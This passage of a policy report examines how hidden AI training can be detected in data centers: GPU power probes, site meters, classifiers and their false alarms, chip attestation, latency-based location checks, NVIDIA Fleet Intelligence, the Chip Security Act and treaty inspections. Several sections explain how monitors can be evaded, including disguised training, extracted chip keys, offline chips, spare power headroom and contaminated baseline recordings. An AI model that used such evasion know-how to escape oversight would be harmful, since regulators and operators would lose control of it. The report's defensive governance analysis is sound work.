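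The equipment could probably be much simpler. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still about 95%. A slower probe might also protect customers better, because a very fast one could reveal more than an inspector needs to know. Other researchers have used physical signals from GPUs to recover a neural network's design, weights and even users' text.

The result has one large gap because all the inference in these recordings was prompt processing, repeated in a loop, with no answers generated. A real chatbot processes prompts and generates answers for many users at once.

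A site with 20,000 GPUs would need a lot of equipment to put a probe on each one. Kimpson and colleagues studied a cheaper option, a single meter on the data center's power supply. Their method looks for the steady rhythm in power draw that a large training run produces, and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

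These figures come entirely from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based the training simulation on published measurements, but had no measured traces to check the inference simulation against. If real chatbots have a more regular rhythm than the simulated ones, the meter will raise more false alarms.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests a third approach, which needs neither a probe nor trustworthy firmware. The inspector's computer sends the GPU a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. A GPU that is busy with other work answers more slowly. In another test, the inspector stores a large block of data in the GPU's memory and checks at random times that it is still there. On an H100, the GPU's reply to a check took over 350 milliseconds longer when the 60-gigabyte block was in the server's main memory instead.

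These tests can show that a GPU is busy or that something has taken up its memory, but not that the GPU is training a model. The competing work in the experiments was inference. Monfared and colleagues give no rates for false alarms or missed cases. The puzzles slow legitimate work, and the stored block takes up about three-quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The approach is therefore better suited to checking GPUs that should be idle than to monitoring GPUs that a customer is using.

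### Disguised training

A customer can disguise training by changing how the training runs. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of their 867 training runs, alternately improving the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. The classifier detected every run that used a kind of disguise included in the examples it was trained on. When they left one kind out of those examples, it detected an average of 92% of the runs disguised that way.

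The classifier did worst against disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it. If it had no examples of the disguise, it caught 43% to 87% of the AI training. An operator therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret. But secrecy makes it harder for a customer to challenge a false alarm, so a regulator might let an independent expert examine the classifier on the customer's behalf.

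Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training. Their improved classifier detected at least 99% of cases for each of three disguises, without having been trained on examples of them. It detected 48% to 88% of cases for the fourth, and at least 98% after they added a separate check for the optimizer update.

Disguising training also slows it down, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. If a large run slowed as much, the 24 days that A needs to reach 10^25 FLOP would become 33 to 78 days. A company may accept such a delay if it has rented GPUs for years, but may not if it is racing a competitor.

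The overhead of disguising a large run is still uncertain, because Gargiulo and Kulp measured it on one GPU with fairly small models. Kimpson and colleagues found one disguise that didn't slow the GPUs, but in a small experiment the model needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. In the simulations, 13% of the runs that used this disguise escaped detection for a whole day.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage. Their results support this for disguises the defender can anticipate, but are less reassuring about a well-funded developer that builds its own copy of the classifier and practices against it. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether such a developer could always win.

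### False alarms among a thousand jobs

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 lawful jobs that aren't training and 10 hidden training jobs. It decides once for each job, with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured:

- false alarms: 1,000 × 3.06% ≈ 31
- true alarms: 10 × 98.9% ≈ 10

The operator gets 41 alarms, and only about a quarter of them are right. In the study, 97% of flagged windows were flagged correctly, because more than half of the runs were training. The classifier is equally good in both cases, but here training is a much smaller share of the workload.

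Disguise makes the ratio worse. The table assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same.

| Hidden jobs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disguised | 10 | 31 | 24% |
| Disguised, 87% detection | 9 | 31 | 22% |
| Disguised, 43% detection | 4 | 31 | 12% |

An operator that automatically canceled every flagged job would mostly be stopping lawful work. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given what can happen to a customer whose operator reports it to a regulator. An alarm is better used as a reason to look more closely, in roughly this order:

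1. Watch the job for longer. An hour contains 120 windows, and if the classifier's mistakes are random, it will wrongly flag only three or four of them. Real training should keep setting it off.
2. Check the number of GPUs, the running time and the network traffic. A job that is far too small to matter under the law needs no further work.
3. Ask the customer what the job was, and compare the answer with anything it declared earlier.
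4. If the answer doesn't fit, ask for the customer's own logs or send an inspector.

The first step can greatly reduce false alarms. A site meter with a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead added up the evidence from successive windows and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

A classifier can consistently misread one kind of work. Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One flagged all the prompt processing in Kimpson's recordings as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but missed one kind of hidden training entirely. Some operators dedicate groups of servers to prompt processing, and the first classifier would flag those servers as training all day. Kimpson and colleagues also expect their site meter to react to some regular but lawful work, such as processing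 large batches of documents.

The second step takes little effort and probably removes the most false alarms, especially if the operator does it before running the classifier. At most 26 jobs of 752 or more GPUs can run at the reference site at once. If all 26 were lawful and none was training, the classifier would raise less than one false alarm on average. Heim and colleagues likewise suggest starting with the few customers that have enough hardware to train a leading model.

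The last two steps require skilled staff. If a specialist needed two days for each of the 41 alarms, checking them all would take 82 working days. The classifier estimates the probability that a workload is training and raises an alarm above a threshold. The operator could raise that threshold to get fewer alarms, but the classifier would then miss more hidden training. A regulator searching for one dangerous run may prefer more alarms, while an operator that has to answer to its customers will probably prefer fewer, so the regulator should set the threshold.

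### Looking for undeclared work instead

Kimpson proposes checking for any work the operator has not declared, rather than for training specifically. The inspector first records the current a GPU draws while doing the declared work. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The inspector needs examples of training only to test the monitor, not to build it.

On one H200, this monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how often a busy chatbot would set off the monitor. Even one alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 2,300 alarms an hour across the reference site. The inspector would have to combine the results from GPUs that work on the same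 job.

The recordings have to include every kind of declared work, because the monitor treats anything else as suspicious. When Kimpson compared a short recording from one day with the same kind of work on other days, 29% of that work looked unfamiliar. The inspector also has to control what runs during the recording, since a monitor built from a contaminated recording can miss training without any sign of a fault.

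An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI calculations that were not on the list also set it off almost continuously. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. The monitor could work well at a site permitted to run only a few known models. It would work poorly for customer B, whose staff may start new kinds of jobs every day.

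### What the classifiers can't yet show

Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs at a time, all in one server. They expect larger runs to be easier to recognize because the GPUs have to communicate so much. This is plausible, and they found disguised training easier to catch on several GPUs than on one. But a run on A's 12,000 GPUs also has failures, restarts and several kinds of network traffic that these tests did not include. The tests also left out chatbots that serve many users at once, which are probably the most common lawful work on a large cluster. The 3.06% false-positive rate may therefore be wrong for the jobs an operator would check most often. All the GPUs came from NVIDIA, so operators that use Google's TPUs or other chips would need new recordings.

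A classifier that recognizes training doesn't show whether the training is allowed. A hospital fine-tuning a small model goes through the same three phases as a developer training a leading one, so the classifier would flag both, and the hospital's flag would be correct but not useful. To tell the two apart, the operator has to combine the label with an estimate of the compute used. Even then, the label describes what the GPUs are doing, not the result. Kimpson's monitor also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every change to the model.

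Reinforcement learning is even harder to identify. A model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the GPUs adjust the model to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, and a developer may do it on separate servers. If B used 5,000 GPUs to generate answers and 1,000 to adjust the model, a classifier might flag only the 1,000, and the operator would count a sixth of the GPUs involved. None of the 2026 studies lists reinforcement learning among its tests. A law that limits training should specify whether generating answers counts as training. The operator would need network records or an explanation from the customer to connect the two groups of servers.

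Outside signs also reveal little about which model is running or what data it uses. Weiss and colleagues could recognize types of neural network, but only among the 26 they had recorded beforehand. Two models of the same design and size perform nearly the same operations, even if one is being trained on poetry and the other on papers about dangerous viruses.

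## Checking which chips are where and whether their reports can be trusted

Compute estimates and classifiers are useful only if their readings come from the right GPUs. An operator could ship 2,000 GPUs to another country, leave their serial numbers in its inventory and report invented readings for them. Attestation makes this harder by having each GPU sign a report about its identity and firmware. A location check times the GPU's reply to limit how far away it could be. With both, an inspector can confirm that a genuine chip is in roughly the right part of the world, but not what the chip is computing or for whom.

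### How attestation works

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each GPU a secret key that stays inside the chip, and issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine GPU.
2. The checker sends the GPU a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
3. The GPU calculates digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. It signs them, together with the challenge, using its secret key.
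4. The checker uses the certificate to verify the signature, and confirms that the reply contains the right challenge.
5. The checker compares the fingerprints with reference values, which the manufacturer produces for each firmware version.

A counterfeit chip fails the check because it has no certified key, a replayed reply fails because it contains an old challenge, and altered firmware fails because its fingerprint doesn't match the expected one. NVIDIA runs an online service that makes this comparison for its own GPUs and returns a pass or a fail. Operators can also make the comparison on their own computers with NVIDIA's free tools.

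A pass does not show what the chip is running or who benefits from the work. A GPU training a prohibited model and a GPU forecasting the weather would both send valid replies. If customer B sublets 1,000 GPUs to a company under an order, those GPUs still pass.

Passing the check also doesn't make a GPU's other readings trustworthy. The signature covers the firmware and settings, but not the figures for power or tensor activity that monitoring software collects through the operating system. Customer A could return valid signatures from all its GPUs and still falsify those figures.

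Attestation fails if someone extracts a chip's key, because any computer with the key can then answer in the chip's place. It also requires trust in the manufacturer. NVIDIA issues both the certificates and the reference values, so a government that suspects NVIDIA of hiding something in its firmware learns little when a chip passes attestation.

### Measuring distance by delay

A valid reply can come over the internet from anywhere, so attestation alone does not show where a chip is. Satellite navigation is a poor solution because, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, GPS signals often can't get through a data center's walls and attackers can fake them. Most proposals instead use a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, which sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply.

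Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km away. The table shows the shortest possible reply times to a landmark server in Singapore, based on approximate straight-line distances.

| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible round trip |
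|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 890 km | 8.9 ms |
| Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and Shenzhen, but the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or western Indonesia. Timing replies to several landmark servers would narrow the area, though probably not enough to distinguish Johor Bahru from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait. Ruling out China is difficult near its borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the border, so a reply to a landmark server there would have to arrive within about a millisecond.

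Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Placing a chip within that distance of a single landmark server would require a round trip of less than a third of a millisecond, including the time the GPU needs to sign.

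Most errors make a chip look farther away than it is, because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delay. An honest operator can therefore fail the check because of a slow connection, but nobody can cheat by making the signal travel faster than light.

The checker can subtract the time a GPU normally takes to sign, but this makes the distance limit less certain. If it subtracts 2 milliseconds and someone finds a way to sign almost instantly, the chip could be 200 km farther away than the calculation allows. A chain of radio links could also be faster than fiber, because radio waves travel about 300 km per millisecond in air. At that speed, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away, which still rules out Hainan.

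A well-funded attacker could extract the key from a GPU in Shenzhen and put it on a computer in Singapore, which could then answer every challenge on time. Each extracted key would hide only one GPU, so hiding a large cluster would require thousands of extractions or a flaw common to all the chips.

Location checks are fairly cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that they would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost could be lower, since a demonstration with H100s used Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks.

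### Chips that do not answer

A landmark server can check a chip's location only if the chip replies to a challenge sent over a network, so the chip must be switched on, connected and running the right software. A smuggler can avoid the check by keeping the chip offline, and can still use it for training.

A GPU that does not reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network the operator has isolated for security. If 40 of the reference site's 20,000 GPUs did not reply, staff could check the servers that hold them. A regulator would have good reason to send an inspector if 2,000 failed to reply for a month.

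Smugglers can also move chips before anyone installs them. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a country that can legally import the chips, then relabel them and ship them to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that delay checks reveal little during shipping and storage. It suggests using the checks to find anomalies, which inspectors can then investigate by video or in person.

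A deadline for the first reply could give early warning that chips have been diverted. On November 30, 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. If the sale had required the GPUs to answer a server in Singapore within a month of delivery, a missing reply could have given that warning in early 2026.

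Location checks do nothing about remote access. INF Tech's rented chips really were in Indonesia, so they would have passed.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA offers attestation to data centers through Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data on the GPUs to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the operator can see its whole fleet on a dashboard. The service checks the GPUs' integrity once a day or on request.

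The agent is read-only, so it can't stop a job or switch off a GPU. NVIDIA has published the agent's code for others to inspect. When NVIDIA first announced the service, it also said that its GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware.

Fleet Intelligence monitors NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The reference site's GPUs are H100s, which are Hopper chips, so the service could list them but not verify them cryptographically. The limit comes from the service, since H100s can sign reports and the demonstration of delay checks used H100s.

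It is less clear how the service establishes location. According to TRT World, an NVIDIA official said before the release that it would use communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's May 2026 description of the finished service explains attestation but not delay measurements. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has not specified how it will verify location during audits. If the service relied on internet addresses or on what the operator enters, an operator could falsify a location much more easily than if it measured delays.

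The service was optional until November 30, 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. A neocloud is a cloud provider that specializes in renting out GPUs for AI. The aim is to let these companies show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). That is five times as many as the reference site has, but Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no total for its installed GPUs, so the share covered is unknown. NVIDIA also did not give a start date for the requirement, list the chips covered or say what happens to a company that refuses.

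The requirement covers neoclouds, so a shell company could try to avoid it by claiming to buy GPUs for its own research. NVIDIA's site visits after delivery might catch some of these buyers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA will check that chips remain in their authorized locations.

Honest neoclouds may also find it hard to comply, because they often don't control the operating system the agent runs in. The operator of the reference site would need customer A, and probably customer C, to cooperate. Together, these customers have 14,000 of the 20,000 GPUs. The operator could make running the agent a condition of the rental contract and treat a missing report as a breach.

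Accounts conflict on what data NVIDIA can see. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the service does not provide data directly to NVIDIA and can't identify smuggled chips on its own. But NVIDIA says that it manages the service the agent sends data to, and that it gathers anonymous information on faults. NVIDIA may host the rest of the data without looking at it. Either way, the service has no data on a smuggled chip whose owner never installs the agent.

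### Confidential computing

Attestation is also the basis of confidential computing, which keeps a customer's code and data hidden from the operator. Suppose customer C wants to run a secret model at the reference site. C starts a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the operator's hypervisor can't read it. C then challenges both the processor and the GPU. The processor's reply includes a fingerprint of the software that started the virtual machine, and the GPU's reply covers its firmware. If both match the expected values, C sends the key that decrypts the model.

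According to NVIDIA, after the GPU passes, the user or the software that manages the machine must mark it as ready before it accepts work. An operator could use this step to refuse GPUs with outdated firmware, but if C controls the virtual machine, C can mark the GPU as ready itself.

A regulator could use the same fingerprints to check a claim about C's work. Suppose the regulator has examined a training program that counts its own operations and stops at 10^25 FLOP. C could run that program and give the regulator a signed operation count and proof of which program produced it. The regulator would not need to see C's data or weights, but it would have to examine the program in advance, because a fingerprint does not reveal what an unfamiliar program does. It would also have to make sure that C was not training the same model on other GPUs.

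Without such an arrangement, confidential computing makes enforcement harder. The operator can still switch C's machines off, but it can only infer what they are doing from outside signs such as power draw and network traffic. C could use the same protection to hide a prohibited training run. A regulator could respond by allowing large confidential workloads only if the customer agrees to prove certain facts about them, such as the total compute used.

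Early versions of confidential computing for GPUs protected only one GPU per virtual machine, far too few to train a large model. NVIDIA later extended the protection to all eight GPUs in an H100 server, and in January 2026 it announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 would protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs. One rack is enough to run most large models, but a training run on customer A's 12,000 GPUs spans 1,500 eight-GPU servers. The customer would have to encrypt the traffic between servers without slowing the run much, and check the signatures of every GPU. Confidential computing is therefore closer to practical for chatbots than for the largest training runs.

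### What the Chip Security Act would require

Buyers who intend to smuggle chips won't volunteer for location checks. The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory for advanced AI chips outside the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the House version in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

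The Act was not yet law on December 4, 2026, but its chances had improved greatly. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

Eastland reports that the Act changed little in these negotiations, so the final text may resemble Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The options include delay checks, on-site audits and signed statements from a US company that keeps continuous control of its chips. The amendment calls these statements "attestations", although they come from the company and are not cryptographic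 signatures produced by the chips.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would first have a reasonable time to repair a faulty check, after which the owner would have to explain why a chip had stopped reporting.

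Supporters of the Act point mainly to smuggling. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that checks would also let owners show that their chips have not reached restricted companies, which could make it easier to comply with export rules. The June version of the Act asks the Commerce Department to consider looser export limits for chips that have mechanisms for such checks.

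### NVIDIA's position

NVIDIA resisted endorsing the Act, and its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed it, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

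NVIDIA's decision to require neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, because it shows that NVIDIA considers some form of tracking practical. However, software that works for cooperative operators may not work against smugglers. NVIDIA has also endorsed legislation, separate from the Chip Security Act, that would authorize the remote-access rule.

NVIDIA's public objections have been more about trust. It argues against putting kill switches and backdoors in GPUs, and Transformer reports that the company sees tracking as part of the same problem because foreign customers might stop buying its chips. That could benefit Chinese competitors such as Huawei, though Transformer noted in 2025 that they were still far behind in quality and scale.

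### Backdoors and China's concern

TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems. NVIDIA denies this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, an American group, also opposes the Act and compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption with built-in government access. A researcher found a major flaw in Clipper in 1994, and only one commercial phone used it.

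The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair. Clipper was designed to let the government read private messages, while a delay check needs only a signed reply that identifies the chip. But a compulsory feature that answers outside messages gives attackers another possible way into the chip, and a flaw in it could affect every exported chip.

Supporters respond that the Act rules out kill switches, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says it explicitly forbids them. The June version only states that the section does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, mechanisms that restrict where a chip works, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It does not prohibit manufacturers from adding these features, and it leaves Commerce's other legal powers intact. It would also let Commerce require enhanced mechanisms later, after studying ways to prevent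 unauthorized use of chips.

China's suspicion is easier to address for today's software than for future versions. Anyone can read the code of NVIDIA's agent and see what it sends, but a later firmware update could add functions that buyers can't inspect. Foster has said he will propose a stricter bill next year that would require chips to have a license to operate. NVIDIA could reassure some foreign buyers by publishing the firmware that answers location challenges and letting them confirm that their GPUs run that version.

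## Proving to an outside inspector that a restriction is in force

Logs, quotas and telemetry all come from the operator. That may be acceptable when the operator is reporting on its customers, but not when the restriction applies to the operator, as with a developer that owns its data center or a state that has signed a treaty. Such an operator can edit the scheduler's records, raise a quota overnight and lower it by morning, or send an inspector false readings. The inspector therefore needs evidence that doesn't pass through the operator's hardware or software.

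A domestic regulator can usually search the building, demand documents and fine people who lie. An inspector under a treaty has only the access that the treaty grants, and the host government may help the operator cheat. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* plans for the worst case, in which a government and all its companies collude. Even they would have to get past every check every time to keep their cheating secret.

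An AI data center could declare its chips and what they are doing, much as most states already declare their nuclear material. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), these states must report how much material they have and where it is. International inspectors regularly verify the reports with on-site measurements, surveillance and checks of the facility's layout.

### What an inspector can check

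| Method | What it establishes | Access needed | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and seal chips | The declared chips are there and have not moved | Server halls and inventory | Size and layout of the site |
| Meter the site's power | An upper limit on how much hardware is running | All incoming cables, generators and batteries | How busy the site is |
| Watch outside network links | What data entered and left | Every cable that leaves the site | Users' requests and model weights, unless the inspector receives only fingerprints |
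| Keep cameras or staff on site | Whether anyone moved or rewired equipment between visits | Permanent presence | Equipment and staff routines |
| Interview employees | Whether their accounts agree | Private conversations | Anything the employees know |
| Rerun a sample of work | The operator really did the work it declared | Weights, data and code, in a sealed room | The operator's most valuable secrets, if the room leaks |

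Counting is the natural starting point, because a power reading means little if the chips have gone elsewhere. IAPS describe visits, announced or not, in which BIS staff or accredited auditors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the operator's inventory. A sample is enough because the chance of finding a gap depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site:

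chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If 200 (1%) of the reference site's 20,000 GPUs were missing, checking 300 at random would reveal this about 95% of the time. The inspector should not save time by checking all eight GPUs in each of 38 random servers, even though this also covers about 300 GPUs. GPUs are usually removed in whole servers, so this check would have only a 32% chance of including one of the 25 missing servers.

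After the count, the inspector can seal the racks so that nobody can remove a server without breaking a seal. Cankaya considers seals helpful but not sufficient against a state, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards also monitor the equipment. Data centers already have security cameras, but the inspector needs separate ones that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Visits during construction can also reveal hidden rooms. These measures take a lot of staff time, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that inspections alone cannot provide continuous monitoring.

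If a site is supposed to be offline, the inspector can unplug its outside cables and seal the sockets. A working site needs its connections, so the inspector has to monitor them instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. Each tap calculates digital fingerprints of the traffic and sends the inspector only those. The operator keeps the data and must produce an unaltered copy of any part the inspector later asks for.

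These taps make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but they don't directly prevent the work itself. Someone could still carry a model the size of Llama 3 405B out on a single disk, so guards also have to check what people take with them.

Interviews are more likely to expose a violation when many people know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, counts 529 contributors listed in Meta's paper on Llama 3. If hundreds of people work on a prohibited model, some may contradict one another or decide to report it. But a government could use a small, closely watched team, and fewer people need to know as AI takes over more of the engineering.

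### Rerunning a sample of the work

Rerunning work requires the most sensitive access. Cankaya's design tries to keep the secrets inside the data center:

1. Taps send the inspector fingerprints of the traffic while the work is running.
2. The inspector later picks some of the fingerprints at random.
3. The operator brings the matching data, the model and its settings into a sealed room on the site.
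4. Computers trusted by the operator, the inspector and a third party separately repeat the calculation.
5. The computers compare their results. If they find no problem, the inspector learns little more than that the sample passed.

If the operator cannot produce the data, it fails the check. If the inspector reruns the computation and gets a different result, the failure is less clear. GPUs round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. Cankaya proposes that the operator record details such as the software version and how many requests the GPU processed together, so that the inspector can reproduce the rounding.

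The sampling formula applies here too. If 1% of the operator's records were false, an inspector who did 300 reruns would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would need about 3,000 reruns for the same chance if 0.1% were false.

Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake the record of a training run that never happened and use the chips for something else. Detecting this requires further tests. Even a genuine record shows only that the declared work took place, so the inspector still has to compare the compute it accounts for with the site's total.

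### The six layers in the RAND paper

The RAND paper covers rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It divides the inspector's task into four questions:

- Did the operator do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the known data centers do any undeclared work?
- Are there undeclared data centers?

A cheater will look for the question the inspector is worst at answering, so even excellent reruns help little if nobody is looking for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which would ideally answer all four questions without relying on the other layers.

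| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign what they do | Attackers may break them, and a rival state may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips, compared with the declared work | The strongest version needs new hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power and similar measurements, combined with reruns | Estimates are imprecise, and reruns need trusted computers |
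| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another or reveal something | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could be ready with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They class cameras, satellite images and inspections of suspected secret sites as supplements, because a cheater could evade any of these alone. An agreement that had to start next month would therefore depend heavily on employees and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and interviews with 18 experts, and did not test the layers.

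*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier catalogue by Scher and Thiergart (November 2024), puts more weight on physical access, concluding that it can often replace technical methods, most of which need years of development. For example, a government that lets inspectors count chips and install cameras doesn't have to wait for chips that can prove their own location. Whether rival governments would agree to such inspections is a political question.

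### Proving that the reference site is off

The reference site's 2,500 servers draw about 10 kilowatts each at full load, or 25 megawatts in total, not counting cooling. Suppose the operator says it has shut the site down, and the inspector's own meter on the incoming cables shows a steady 1 megawatt.

This rules out most of the site's normal work. Even if all the power went to servers, the site could run only 100 of them at full load, for a total of 800 GPUs. At 40% utilization, those GPUs would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

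The reading also shows that most servers are off, not just idle. At 2 kilowatts each, 2,500 idle servers would draw 5 megawatts. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100 draws 63 to 96 watts. If H100s are similar, the site's 20,000 GPUs alone would draw at least 1.26 megawatts.

But 800 busy GPUs still exceed the US remote-access threshold of 758 H100s, and they could run 100 copies of a model the size of Llama 3 405B. The operator could also run more GPUs on the same power by slowing each one down. If power caps reduced each server to 3 kilowatts, 1 megawatt would run 333 servers, and the operator would get more total computation if each server still did more than 30% of its normal work.

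Opening and sealing the circuit breakers that feed the racks is safer than subtracting the normal use of lights, pumps and network switches from the power reading, because the operator could later turn those off and use the power for servers. If the reading falls to 50 kilowatts once the breakers are open, at most five servers can be running at full load.

The meter also has to record short peaks. A data center that averages 1 megawatt over a day uses 24 megawatt-hours. That is enough to run all 2,500 servers at full load for 58 minutes, which might be long enough for a cyberattack.

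Finally, the meter doesn't measure electricity from other sources, so the inspector has to find any second grid connection and check the generators and batteries. Generating another 24 megawatts on site would burn roughly 6,000 liters of diesel an hour, so regular fuel deliveries would be suspicious. The inspector still has to count the chips, because the reading would be just as low if the operator had moved the GPUs to another building.

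### Why "only inference" is harder to prove

If the site may run chatbots but not train models, it might draw 20 megawatts whether or not the operator obeys, so a power reading alone no longer shows compliance. The inspector has to show that none of this power is used for hidden training.

Energy per operation varies too much for a simple calculation. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each 16-bit operation, depending mainly on the numbers the GPU was multiplying. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy. An inspector who doesn't know the numbers has to allow for 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the declared work needs only 1.10, the operator has 1.09 picojoules to spare for each operation. That is enough for about two hidden 8-bit operations, which can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

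The GPU also needs time for the hidden work. The worst case occurs when the declared work takes 42% of the GPU's capacity. The A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the remaining time allows:

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

Therefore, if everything favors the cheater at once, the power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the GPU could do at full speed in the declared format. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. Under their strictest assumptions, including that the inspector could rerun the declared work at a known operating point, the limit fell to 5.9%. If the reference site's GPUs behaved like the A100, 5.9% would still equal the work of 1,180 GPUs at peak speed. The 1-megawatt reading at the closed site allowed for only 800.

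Another method compares the electric current with recordings of permitted work, but Kimpson found that a little secret training during the recording can make it fail. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss training hidden alongside inference. The monitor still detected training that ran alone, so a simple test with known training would not have revealed the problem.

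Making large training runs impractical may be easier than detecting them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group that produces 50,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, needs to send 200 kilobytes a second. At that speed, exchanging a full set of updates for a model the size of Llama 3 405B, about 810 gigabytes, would take 47 days. Even with the 500-fold reduction in traffic that researchers have achieved on small models, it would take more than two hours.

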